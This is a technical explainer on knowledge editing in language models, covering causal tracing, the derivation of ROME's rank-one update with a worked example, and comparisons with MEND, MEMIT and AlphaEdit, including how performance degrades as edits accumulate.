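If restoring a state makes "Seattle" likely again, that state carries information the model needs for the answer. Restoring the state at each token and layer in turn shows where that information is.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0% normally and 8.5% with the noise. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise. Restoring states at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected just before the model answers. The effect at the subject's name was the new finding, because at that point the model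 has not yet read what the prompt asks about the subject.

They then restored the outputs of the MLPs and of attention separately. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring one layer's output usually did almost nothing. The information therefore seems to build up over several layers, which does not quite fit a method that rewrites only one.

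A further test supported the role of the MLPs. When the researchers restored an early state but held the later MLP outputs at their noisy values, restoring it no longer had an effect. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not have a similar effect.

These are averages, and some facts don't fit the pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". "Norvik Tools" also ends in a common word, so it could be another exception.

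Later work found the same general pattern in other models. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the strongest effects are at the last subject token in GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and two Qwen models. The layer with the strongest effect varies more than the token position. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions of a rule had their largest effects in layers 2–4, while specific instances peaked in layers 13–15. *Moir* (2026) found that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests. A layer that suits a base model may therefore be wrong for its chat version.

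### The matrix as a store of keys and values

An MLP's second matrix, W_proj (*W* below), multiplies a long list of numbers to produce the MLP's output. Meng and colleagues call the list a key, *k*, and the output a value, *v*. The matrix has stored a key and its value if *Wk* = *v*.

One matrix can hold many pairs. Suppose the keys *k*₁, *k*₂, ... all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Then the matrix

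*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + ...

stores every pair exactly, because multiplying it by *k*₁ leaves *v*₁ and makes every other term zero. If the keys overlap, the other terms don't quite vanish, so each output contains traces of other values. Keys in a trained model do overlap, and they far outnumber the dimensions available. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600.

On this view, the key at the end of "Norvik Tools" represents the firm, and the value contains what the model has learned about it, such as its products and its chief executive, Anna Berg. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. To change the stored chief executive, ROME keeps the key and replaces the value.

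### Finding the key and the new value

To get the key, the software runs the model on the subject's name and records the numbers that enter *W* at the name's last token. Earlier text affects these numbers, so the software puts various short random texts in front of the name and averages the results. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score, which combines reliability, generalisation and locality, fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

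The new value takes a short search. The software replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector *z*, then uses gradient descent to adjust *z* while leaving the weights alone. The search minimises

−log *p*(new answer | prompt, *z*) + λ · KL(predictions with *z*, original predictions)

The first term is small when the model gives "Daniel Osei" a high probability after "The chief executive of Norvik Tools is". In the second term, KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The software calculates KL for the prompt "Norvik Tools is a", so a *z* that made the model treat the firm as something other than a toolmaker would increase this term. The search stops after at most 20 steps, and the final *z* is *v*.

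That second term checks only one prompt, so an edit can still change what the model writes about the subject in other ways. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Microsoft had developed the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this kind of error essence drift.

### Deriving the update

Let the columns of a matrix *K* be all the keys that the model already uses, and let the columns of *V* be their values. The new matrix *W′* must give exactly *v* for the edited key *k*, and should otherwise fit the old pairs as closely as possible:

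minimise ‖*W′K* − *V*‖² subject to *W′k* = *v*

The derivation assumes that the old matrix *W* is already the best fit to the old pairs, which means that

*WKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ

If *V* means the outputs that *W* gives now, the fit is perfect by definition, so this assumption holds however the model was trained.

Adding the constraint brings in a vector *L* of Lagrange multipliers, the standard device for minimising something under a condition. The best *W′* then satisfies

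*W′KK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ + *Lk*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for *W* and writing *C* for *KK*ᵀ gives

(*W′* − *W*)*C* = *Lk*ᵀ

*C* is symmetric, so multiplying both sides by its inverse gives the update:

*W′* = *W* + *L*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

The condition *W′k* = *v* then determines *L*. Substituting the update into it gives *Wk* + *L*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k* = *v*. The product (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k* is a single number, so

*L* = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

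The top of this fraction is the gap between the output the editor wants and the output the matrix gives now.

*C* summarises how often, and how strongly, other keys point in each direction. Nobody has a list of every key a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 keys recorded while GPT-2 XL processed Wikipedia articles. These keys came from every kind of token, not just names. Only the relative sizes of the entries in *C* matter, because doubling every entry would leave the update unchanged.

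The update is "rank one", meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row of numbers. It can still change all of the matrix's roughly 10 million weights.

### A worked example

A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show how the formula spreads a change. Let *W* be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let

*C* = diag(4, 1), *k* = (1, 1), *v* = (3, 1)

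This *C* describes a model in which keys along the first axis are four times as common as keys of the same length along the second. The calculation goes as follows:

- *C*⁻¹*k* = (1/4, 1) = (0.25, 1)
- (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
- *v* − *Wk* = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)
- *L* = (2, 0) / 1.25 = (1.6, 0)
- *L*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ = [[0.4, 1.6], [0, 0]]

Adding this change to the identity matrix gives *W′* = [[1.4, 1.6], [0, 1]]. The table shows what *W′* does to the edited key and four others.

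| Key | Output before | Output after | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 0), a common key | (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) | 0.4 |
| (0, 1), a rare key | (0, 1) | (1.6, 1) | 1.6 |
| (0.9, 1), close to the edited key | (0.9, 1) | (2.86, 1) | 1.96 |
| (4, −1) | (4, −1) | (4, −1) | 0 |

The edit is precise in the sense that it gives exactly the right output for *k*. It isn't confined to *k*, though. Any other key *q* moves by

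(*v* − *Wk*) · (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*q* / (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*

so its output shifts along the same line as the edited one, by an amount that depends on its overlap with *k*. A key stays put only if this overlap is exactly zero, as it is for (4, −1). A key very close to *k* gets nearly the whole change. If that key belonged to Halden Pumps, the model might start naming Osei as the head of Halden as well.

*C* moves the side effects from common keys to rare ones rather than removing them. If the formula ignored frequency by using the identity matrix in place of *C*, the common key and the rare key would each move by 1. With four common keys for every rare one, the total squared movement would be 4 × 1² + 1² = 5. With *C*, the common key moves by 0.4 and the rare key by 1.6, so the total is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2. That is the smallest total possible, but the rare key moves four times as far as the common one.

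A locality test on ordinary text will therefore mostly sample the inputs that the formula protects best. If the model is for a trade directory, whose users often ask about obscure firms, the test should include questions about such firms.

A two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because keys with thousands of numbers have far more room to point in different directions. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that keys for different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. One edit should therefore have little effect on most other subjects. But some subjects may still have very similar keys despite the low average, and small effects can add up over many edits.

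The formula is also exact only for the matrix's output. The model's answer can still be wrong, because in real use the name "Norvik Tools" produces a key near *k* rather than exactly *k*, and the later layers have to turn the value into the right words.

### Learned editors

MEND uses a trained network, rather than a formula, to turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a weight change. For one token, the gradient for a matrix is δ*u*ᵀ, where *u* is the matrix's input and δ describes how the loss changes with its output. The network alters *u* and δ, and the scaled product of the altered versions is the change to the weights. For one token, this change has the same rank-one form as ROME's, with *L* in place of the altered δ and *C*⁻¹*k* in place of the altered *u*.

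ROME uses *C* to protect the model's other answers, whereas MEND learns to protect them beforehand through many practice edits, in which training rewards the new answer and penalises changes to the model's other predictions. Meng and colleagues estimate that this training takes hours to days, after which an edit takes about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME.

The comparison of methods used GPT-2 XL and the false facts in CounterFact. The scores show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For neighbouring subjects, they show how often the old answer remained more probable.

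| Method | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| MEND, trained on Wikipedia text | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Training MEND on the same kind of edit made it far better at handling rewordings but made the edited model's answers about neighbouring subjects much worse. The same problem appeared in free text. When the standard version of MEND was used to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. With ROME, the model kept Millikan's field unchanged and described Curie as working with the surgeon Joseph Lister.

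ROME's near-perfect scores come from a lenient test, in which the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. Both ROME and MEND did much worse under Yang and colleagues' realistic scoring. Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare text from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. The volunteers were more likely to find ROME's text consistent with the new fact but less likely to find it fluent, a drawback that the automatic scores did not show.

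### Does it matter where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence for their theory. They tried the edit at many combinations of layer and token, and it worked best at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had shown the largest effects. Editing attention near the end of the prompt instead made the model repeat the new answer without applying it when the prompt was worded differently. On their project page, they describe this contrast as the difference between knowing a fact and saying it.

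Those results are averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the match holds for individual facts. If a model keeps one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, editing layer 5 should work better on the first. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but edits to the normal layers still worked.

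For edits to layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect at that layer and the edit's success was −0.13. A positive correlation would have supported the theory. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One weakness of this test is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other models, datasets and measures of success, and with constrained fine-tuning in place of ROME. They also tried tasks where location might matter more, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation, in a task that used the same noisy input as the tracing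 itself and has little practical use.

Their explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model originally stored it. Every layer adds to the same running hidden state, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh those from several others. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show a more specific mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Changing activations along a chosen direction can switch on a "dormant parallel pathway", a route to the output that the model doesn't normally use. The answer then changes as if the researcher had found the right feature, even though the original feature played no part. They link this effect to rank-one fact edits.

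Later experiments weakened the case that a successful edit shows where a model stores information. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* found that fine-tuning nearly any layer could teach a model new facts. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran a similar test on truthfulness. Earlier researchers had trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of a model's 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up its attention layers) to tell true answers from false ones. They picked the 16 heads whose classifiers worked best. Changing those heads made the model's answers more truthful, which seemed to confirm that the model represents truthfulness there. Wang and Veitch repeated this on Alpaca-7B and at first got the same result, with the chosen heads working far better than random ones.

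But the standard method of changing the heads relied on the same activations that had been used to choose them. When Wang and Veitch instead optimized the change for each set of heads, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning attention throughout the model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked about as well. The experiment changed a general tendency through attention, whereas ROME changes a fact through MLPs, so it doesn't test ROME's theory directly. But it shows why a successful edit is weak evidence about where a model originally stored something.

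Defenders of editing can accept this point without giving up the method, because an edit can work even if the theory of localisation is wrong. David Bau, a co-author of the ROME paper, later took roughly this position. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) note that the places tracing identifies aren't necessarily the best ones to edit, citing Hase and colleagues. They applied ROME to Mamba, a language model without attention or MLP layers, and found that it worked across a range of early and middle layers. Location still mattered, since for two of the three matrices they tried, generalisation dropped after about layer 43, which is around where tracing had shown that the role of the subject's last token ended.

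Tracing therefore seems to be a good guide to which token to edit and a rough guide to which part of the model, but a poor guide to the best layer for a particular fact. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, so a fact may have no best layer of its own. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) similarly reports that most facts share the same best layer for editing.

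Even the rough guide doesn't work in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing results and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA, but a much weaker one in Dream. The researchers therefore chose where to edit by trying different layers and measuring the results, which is the safest approach for any new model. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists the location of facts as an open problem, and cites evidence that editing later layers, including their attention, can work better than editing early MLPs.

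### Why the edit works in only one direction

The edit changes the matrix's output only to the extent that the incoming key overlaps with *k*, which comes from the end of the name "Norvik Tools". The question "Which firm does Daniel Osei run?" doesn't mention Norvik. The key at "Osei" normally overlaps little with *k*, so the matrix gives almost the same output as before the edit, and the model has no new information about Osei.

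Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found that models edited with ROME answered fewer than half of reversed questions correctly.

Other ways of referring to the firm have the same problem. An abbreviation, a former name or a description such as "the toolmaker that Anna Berg used to run" produces its own key, and the edit carries over only if that key is close to *k*. Besides the edit to "Norvik Tools", the Norvik change request needs one edit for Osei's firm, with Osei as the subject, and another for Berg's present job, with Berg as the subject.

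Tying the edit to the name can also make it too broad. In GPT-style models, each token receives information only from earlier tokens. The prompts "Norvik Tools has a chief executive called" and "Norvik Tools has a finance director called" are identical up to the end of the firm's name, so they produce the same key there, and the edited matrix outputs the same new value for both. Only the later layers can keep Osei out of the answer about the finance director. The search for *v* does not ensure that they will, because it checks other facts only with the prompt "Norvik Tools is a".

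Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspect that editing a fact in the weights mainly links the subject's last token to the new answer, largely regardless of the surrounding words. In their tests, edited models tended to give the new answer even when the prompt ended in "is not".

### Several facts about one subject

Suppose Norvik has also moved its head office. A second ROME edit would use nearly the same key as the first, and the formula guarantees only the latest value for that key. In the worked example, the output for *k* = (1, 1) was (3, 1) after the first edit. Using the same formula to set the output to (1, 4) changes the matrix to [[1, 0], [0.6, 3.4]]. This returns the first number of the output to 1, its value before either edit. In a real model, the search for the second value starts from the edited model, so some of the first fact may survive,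 but nothing in the search protects it.

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found this effect in practice. CounterFact averages only 1.1 facts per subject and could hardly reveal the problem, so they built a test set of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. They tried six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one. MEND and fine-tuning showed little difference, but they were generally less effective to begin with.

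To confirm that later edits were damaging earlier ones, Duan and colleagues compared sequences in which the first and last edits had the same subject with sequences in which they didn't. The first fact scored much lower when the last edit had the same subject. They also found that the keys for pairs of facts about one subject had cosine similarities close to 1.

An obvious remedy is to edit all the facts about a subject together, which MEMIT-Merge does by searching for a single value that makes the model give every new answer. Liu and colleagues found that this works when the prompt has the same form as the edit, such as "The chief executive of Norvik Tools is", but often fails when a user asks a question or gives an instruction. That is a serious fault in a chat product, where users mostly write questions and instructions.

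They traced the failure to two causes. One is that a value used for several facts tolerates less error. To test this, they added random noise to the value and measured how much the model could tolerate before its accuracy on the original prompts fell below a set level, such as 90%. The average limit, measured as the length of the noise vector, was 92.9 for isolated edits but only 23.3 for joint edits about one subject.

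The edit also enlarged the small differences between keys for different wordings of the same fact, which had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. Rewording the prompt shifted the edited output by 26.1 on average, which is above the limit for a joint edit but well below the limit for an isolated one.

Liu and colleagues attribute the enlargement to *C*. In the worked example, if a new wording shifts the key by 0.1 in the rare direction, the edit adds a further 0.16 to the output, compared with 0.1 if the identity matrix replaces *C*. In Qwen2.5-7B, this replacement cut the average shift from 26.1 to 17.4, which is within the limit for joint edits. Their method, RoSE, makes the same replacement and also searches for the value using several forms of each prompt. They report that RoSE makes edited models much better at using the new facts when following instructions.

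They argue that *C* isn't needed to protect other facts because the keys for different subjects are nearly perpendicular. The average similarity of 0.04 supports this for a typical pair of subjects, but not for every pair. The average also covers only subjects, whereas Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from all the words in Wikipedia articles. Anyone who leaves *C* out should check that the edited model still answers correctly about similar firms and still handles ordinary text that mentions no firm.

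## Making many edits and measuring the damage

ROME writes one fact at a time, and its formula guarantees only the latest one. A deployed model may need hundreds of corrections, some known together and others arriving over months. Two later methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, adapt ROME's formula for making many edits. Both delay the damage from repeated editing, AlphaEdit by a wide margin, but it still appears in tests with enough edits.

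### Writing a batch of facts

ROME insists that the edited matrix give exactly the new value for the edited key. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drops that demand. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, this is the main difference between the two objectives: MEMIT only asks for the new facts to fit as closely as possible, in the same least-squares sense as the old ones. Let the columns of *K*₁ be the keys of all the new facts and the columns of *V*₁ their new values. The new matrix *W′* should

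minimise ‖*W′K* − *V*‖² + ‖*W′K*₁ − *V*₁‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*W′*(*C* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ) = *VK*ᵀ + *V*₁*K*₁ᵀ

where *C* is *KK*ᵀ, as before. The old matrix already satisfies *WC* = *VK*ᵀ, so subtracting *W*(*C* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ) from both sides leads to

*W′* = *W* + *DK*₁ᵀ(*C* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here *D* = *V*₁ − *WK*₁ is the difference between the outputs the editor wants and the matrix's current outputs. The calculation includes all the new facts at once, so none is added last and overwrites the others.

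With MEMIT, however, every edit falls short of its target. In the earlier example, *W* was the identity matrix, *C* was diag(4, 1), and the edit had to move the output for (1, 1) to (3, 1). MEMIT's formula adds [[0.22, 0.89], [0, 0]] and moves the output only to (2.11, 1). But it also disturbs the other outputs less. The output for the common key (1, 0) moves by 0.22 instead of 0.4, and the output for the rare key (0, 1) by 0.89 instead of 1.6. With a *C* one tenth the size, the edit would reach (2.85, 1). The overall size of *C* didn't matter in ROME, but here it determines how heavily the formula weights old facts relative to new ones. Meng and colleagues multiply their estimate of *C* by a constant, typically 15,000, which the operator has to tune.

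MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers, on the grounds that smaller changes to each matrix are safer. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, the software searches for a hidden state at layer 8, at the last token of the subject's name, that makes the model give the new answer.
2. At layer 3, it applies the formula to all the facts at once, aiming to close one sixth of the gap between the present layer 8 state and the wanted one.
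3. It runs the edited model again, because the change to layer 3 has altered the keys in every later layer. At layer 4 it aims to close a fifth of the gap that remains, at layer 5 a quarter, and so on. Layer 8 takes whatever is left, including any shortfall from earlier layers.

Meng and colleagues used this procedure for the 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J mentioned earlier, on which MEMIT scored 98.9% for reliability. The edited model's text stayed about as varied as the original's. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 50.2%, about what guessing between the old and new answers would give. It worked well up to 10 edits but was getting worse by 32. For small numbers of edits, ROME's changes carried over to reworded prompts better than MEMIT's, probably because ROME fits each new fact exactly while MEMIT fits it approximately.

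Those 10,000 facts went in as one batch. That suits a developer with a long list of known errors, but not one who learns in March that Norvik has a new chief executive and in May that Halden Pumps does too. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a test in which MEMIT made 2,000 edits to GPT-J one at a time. GPT-J lost a little over a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, but its answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse. A developer can avoid editing an already edited model by keeping the original weights and applying all the accumulated edits to them each time a correction arrives. Writing a batch of 10,000 facts took Meng and colleagues about seven and a half hours.

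### Keeping the change away from protected keys

MEMIT balances preserving old facts against adding new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts the change to directions that the protected keys don't use.

To find those directions, the software computes the eigenvectors of *C*. These are perpendicular, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the protected keys point along it. If the eigenvalue is zero, no protected key has a component in that direction. If the columns of *U* are these unused directions, multiplying a key by *P* = *UU*ᵀ keeps only the part of the key that lies along them. A protected key *q* has no such part, so *Pq* = 0, and a weight change of the form Δ*P* leaves the output for *q* unchanged.

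Suppose that (1, 0) is the only protected key in the example. The unused direction is (0, 1), and *P* = diag(0, 1). The edited key (1, 1) has a part along that direction, so the whole edit can go there:

Δ*P* = [[0, 2], [0, 0]]

The output for (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), as required, and the output for (1, 0) doesn't change, whereas ROME changed it by 0.4. But the output for the unprotected key (0, 1) changes by 2, compared with 1.6 under ROME. If (0, 1) also had to be protected, *P* would be zero and no edit would be possible.

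Real models are close to that last situation. The protected keys come from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia material, and a key in GPT-2 XL has only 6,400 numbers, so the samples will use nearly every direction at least slightly. Eigenvalues are therefore rarely exactly zero, and Fang and colleagues count anything up to 0.01 as zero. If the two protected keys are (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.005, so the software treats the second direction as free and makes the same edit as before. Each protected output then moves by 0.1. One such edit may be harmless, but the method no longer guarantees that protected outputs stay the same.

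Protection also extends only to keys like those in the sample, and the software computes *P* once, from the original model. Earlier edits get weaker cover. The full formula is

Δ*P* = *DK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

where the columns of *K*ₚ are the keys of facts edited in previous rounds. The term containing *K*ₚ penalises changes to those facts without forbidding them, and *I*, the identity matrix, keeps the change small. (The example above leaves both out.)

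The protection was far from complete in Fang and colleagues' own tests. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in rounds of 100. Before the edits, the model gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one on 89.5% of questions about neighbouring subjects. Afterwards it did so on 67.9%, which is still much better than the 51.6% with MEMIT.

### What happens as edits accumulate

Each ROME edit also moves the outputs for keys that overlap with the edited one, and these side effects add up. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the formula to a sequence. After *n* edits, the output for any other key *q* has moved by

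*p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + ... + *p*ₙ*d*ₙ

where *d*ᵢ is the change that edit *i* made at its own key and *p*ᵢ is the fraction of that change that reaches *q*. If every fraction were 0.01, then 1,000 edits of equal size could move an unrelated output by ten times the size of one edit, provided all the shifts pointed the same way. If they pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, leaving about a third of one edit. Hu and colleagues found overlap in every layer of every model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most fractions were near zero, but a few were large. Larger models kept their keys closer to perpendicular, which suggests that they should tolerate more edits.

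Ren and colleagues measured the decline in practice in a study at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They edited Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one fact at a time with the ZsRE question set, let the model write answers freely, and had a larger model judge whether each answer was right. The judge agreed with human checkers on 96% of a sample of 250. The table gives reliability over all edits made so far.

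| Edits made | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 75% | 83% |
| 200 | 0% | 73% | 84% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Full question set | 0% | 0% | 69% |

The researchers also separated the model's confident errors from its less confident ones. For the confident errors, ROME's reliability fell from 83% after one edit to 6% after 100. MEMIT's fell from 85% to 70%, and AlphaEdit's fell only from 86% to 84%.

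In MEMIT's column, reliability hardly changed over the first 500 edits, then fell to almost nothing somewhere in the next 500. Passing tests on the early edits did not predict this failure, which should concern anyone who plans to edit a live model regularly. Yang and colleagues' near-zero scores for ROME and MEMIT after 1,000 edits fit this pattern.

AlphaEdit declined gradually, but its performance depended heavily on the model and the settings. Changing the strength of the term that keeps edits small raised its reliability on the full set from 37% to 67%. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, it scored close to zero after the full sequence at both settings tested.

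### Locality and general ability

Ren and colleagues measured locality by comparing answers with the dataset's reference answers, which the unedited model matched only 14.3% of the time. AlphaEdit scored 8.4% after the full question set, so it lost about two fifths of the correct answers the test could detect, while ROME and MEMIT lost all of them.

A second check compared each answer, token by token, with the unedited model's. With AlphaEdit, 20.7% of answers were identical after a single edit and 1.3% after the full sequence. This test is very strict, since it counts a harmless rewording as a failure. Even the study's retrieval baseline, which left the weights unchanged and beat every weight-editing method on reliability, kept only 46% of answers identical. The true damage to unrelated answers is probably between the two checks' estimates.

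The researchers tested whether editing harmed abilities beyond factual recall. They edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and gave it five sets of mathematics problems. Its average score before any edits was 53.5%.

| Method | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.7% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9% | 53.1% |

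None of the edits involved mathematics, so a score of zero means that ROME and MEND had broken the model altogether. AlphaEdit left the model's mathematical ability intact, and its average on three broader tests of knowledge and reasoning fell only from 54.2% to 52.9%. After 100 edits, though, this model gave the new answer just 46% of the time, partly because its written-out reasoning sometimes started with the new answer but ended with a different one.

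### A theory based on weak directions

Ren and colleagues also suggest why small weight changes can do so much harm. A layer's hidden states vary widely along some directions and very little along others. An edit may cause a shift that is minor compared with the normal signal where the states vary widely, but a shift of the same size may swamp the signal where they vary little.

To measure this, they run *n* texts through the model, collect the hidden states at one layer, subtract the average, and compute the singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σ, and the typical size of the signal along a direction is σ/√*n*. If an edit moves the state by *c* along that direction, the relative change is

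*R* = √*n* · |*c*| / σ

Suppose *n* is 10,000 and an edit shifts the state by 0.1. In a direction with σ = 500, the typical signal is 5, so *R* is 0.02 and the edit is 2% of the signal. In a direction with σ = 0.5, the typical signal is 0.005 and *R* is 20. Singular values in real models span even wider ranges. At layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest was about 75 million times the smallest. If successive edits push the same way, *R* also grows in proportion to their number.

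The formula is a definition, but the argument built on it needs three assumptions. The first is that some directions are very weak, which the measurements support. The second is that a single edit is small enough for a first-order approximation to hold, which was roughly true in most of the layers they checked. The third is that the directions stay the same as edits accumulate. This assumption fails quickly, starting with the weak directions that matter most to the theory. Ren and colleagues compared sets of directions before and after editing, with 1 meaning fully aligned. After one ROME edit, the 10 strongest directions scored 0.999, but the 2,000 strongest, which include many weaker ones, scored 0.002. The researchers reply that real damage may then be worse than the theory predicts, which is possible, but the formula no longer describes that damage.

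A larger gap is that the theory doesn't show how disturbed hidden states lead to wrong answers. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the model uses its weak directions for anything, or that edits push towards them in particular. In their data, one ROME edit pushed *R* above 1 for 4,095 of the 4,096 directions at layer 20, yet a model with one ROME edit still works. AlphaEdit and MEMIT produced the same count, so after a single edit this measure doesn't distinguish the method that later collapses from the one that doesn't.

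Some of the measurements are also odd. At layer 30, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all had an average shift of 9.00 and a largest shift of 23.10 after one edit. ROME rewrites one matrix and MEMIT rewrites several, so the identical figures suggest that something other than the edits caused most of the shift.

The best evidence for the theory is that *R* rose as performance fell over a sequence of edits. Its rank correlation with reliability was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, if damage grows with each edit, any other quantity that grows with each edit will correlate with it. Ren and colleagues call the theory "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory", which seems right. Hu and colleagues' account, in which overlapping keys let side effects accumulate, rests on fewer assumptions, though it too covers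 only the output of one matrix.

### Thousands of edits with general ability intact

Neither theory proves that repeated editing must ruin a model. The best evidence against this is that some methods can now make thousands of edits without ruining the model. Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on six language tasks, including judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases and answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Scores stayed at their original level after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, but were approaching zero by 2,000 edits with the older methods.

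Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and extended it to 10,000 edits. They confirmed the stability up to 3,000 edits. Beyond roughly 5,000, Llama 3 8B deteriorated, and by 10,000 its score on the multiple-choice test had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. It also became worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound alarming.

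Suresh and Hariharan's counts of successful edits are harder to interpret. All four models they tested scored about 49% at 5,000 edits, no better than guessing, but GPT-J was back at 98% by 10,000. Another 5,000 edits shouldn't repair a ruined model, so the measurement at 5,000 may be wrong, though they leave the question open.

AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 3B but not on Gemma 2 2B, possibly because Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state. This breaks the assumption that an edit adds exactly the intended amount.

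On CounterFact, Fang and colleagues' headline scores for successful edits come from the same lenient comparison of probabilities as ROME's near-perfect scores. None of their headline scores for successful edits come from free generation. They did have the edited models write text, but scored it for fluency and consistency with the new fact, not for whether it answered a question correctly. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't reproduce those text scores. Their edited models wrote incoherent text, even though the probability scores matched the original paper almost exactly. A fault in the published code explains some of this, because the unedited models' text was bad too. Replacing the faulty function improved the unedited models' text but not the edited models', and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the remaining cause was another bug or the editing itself.

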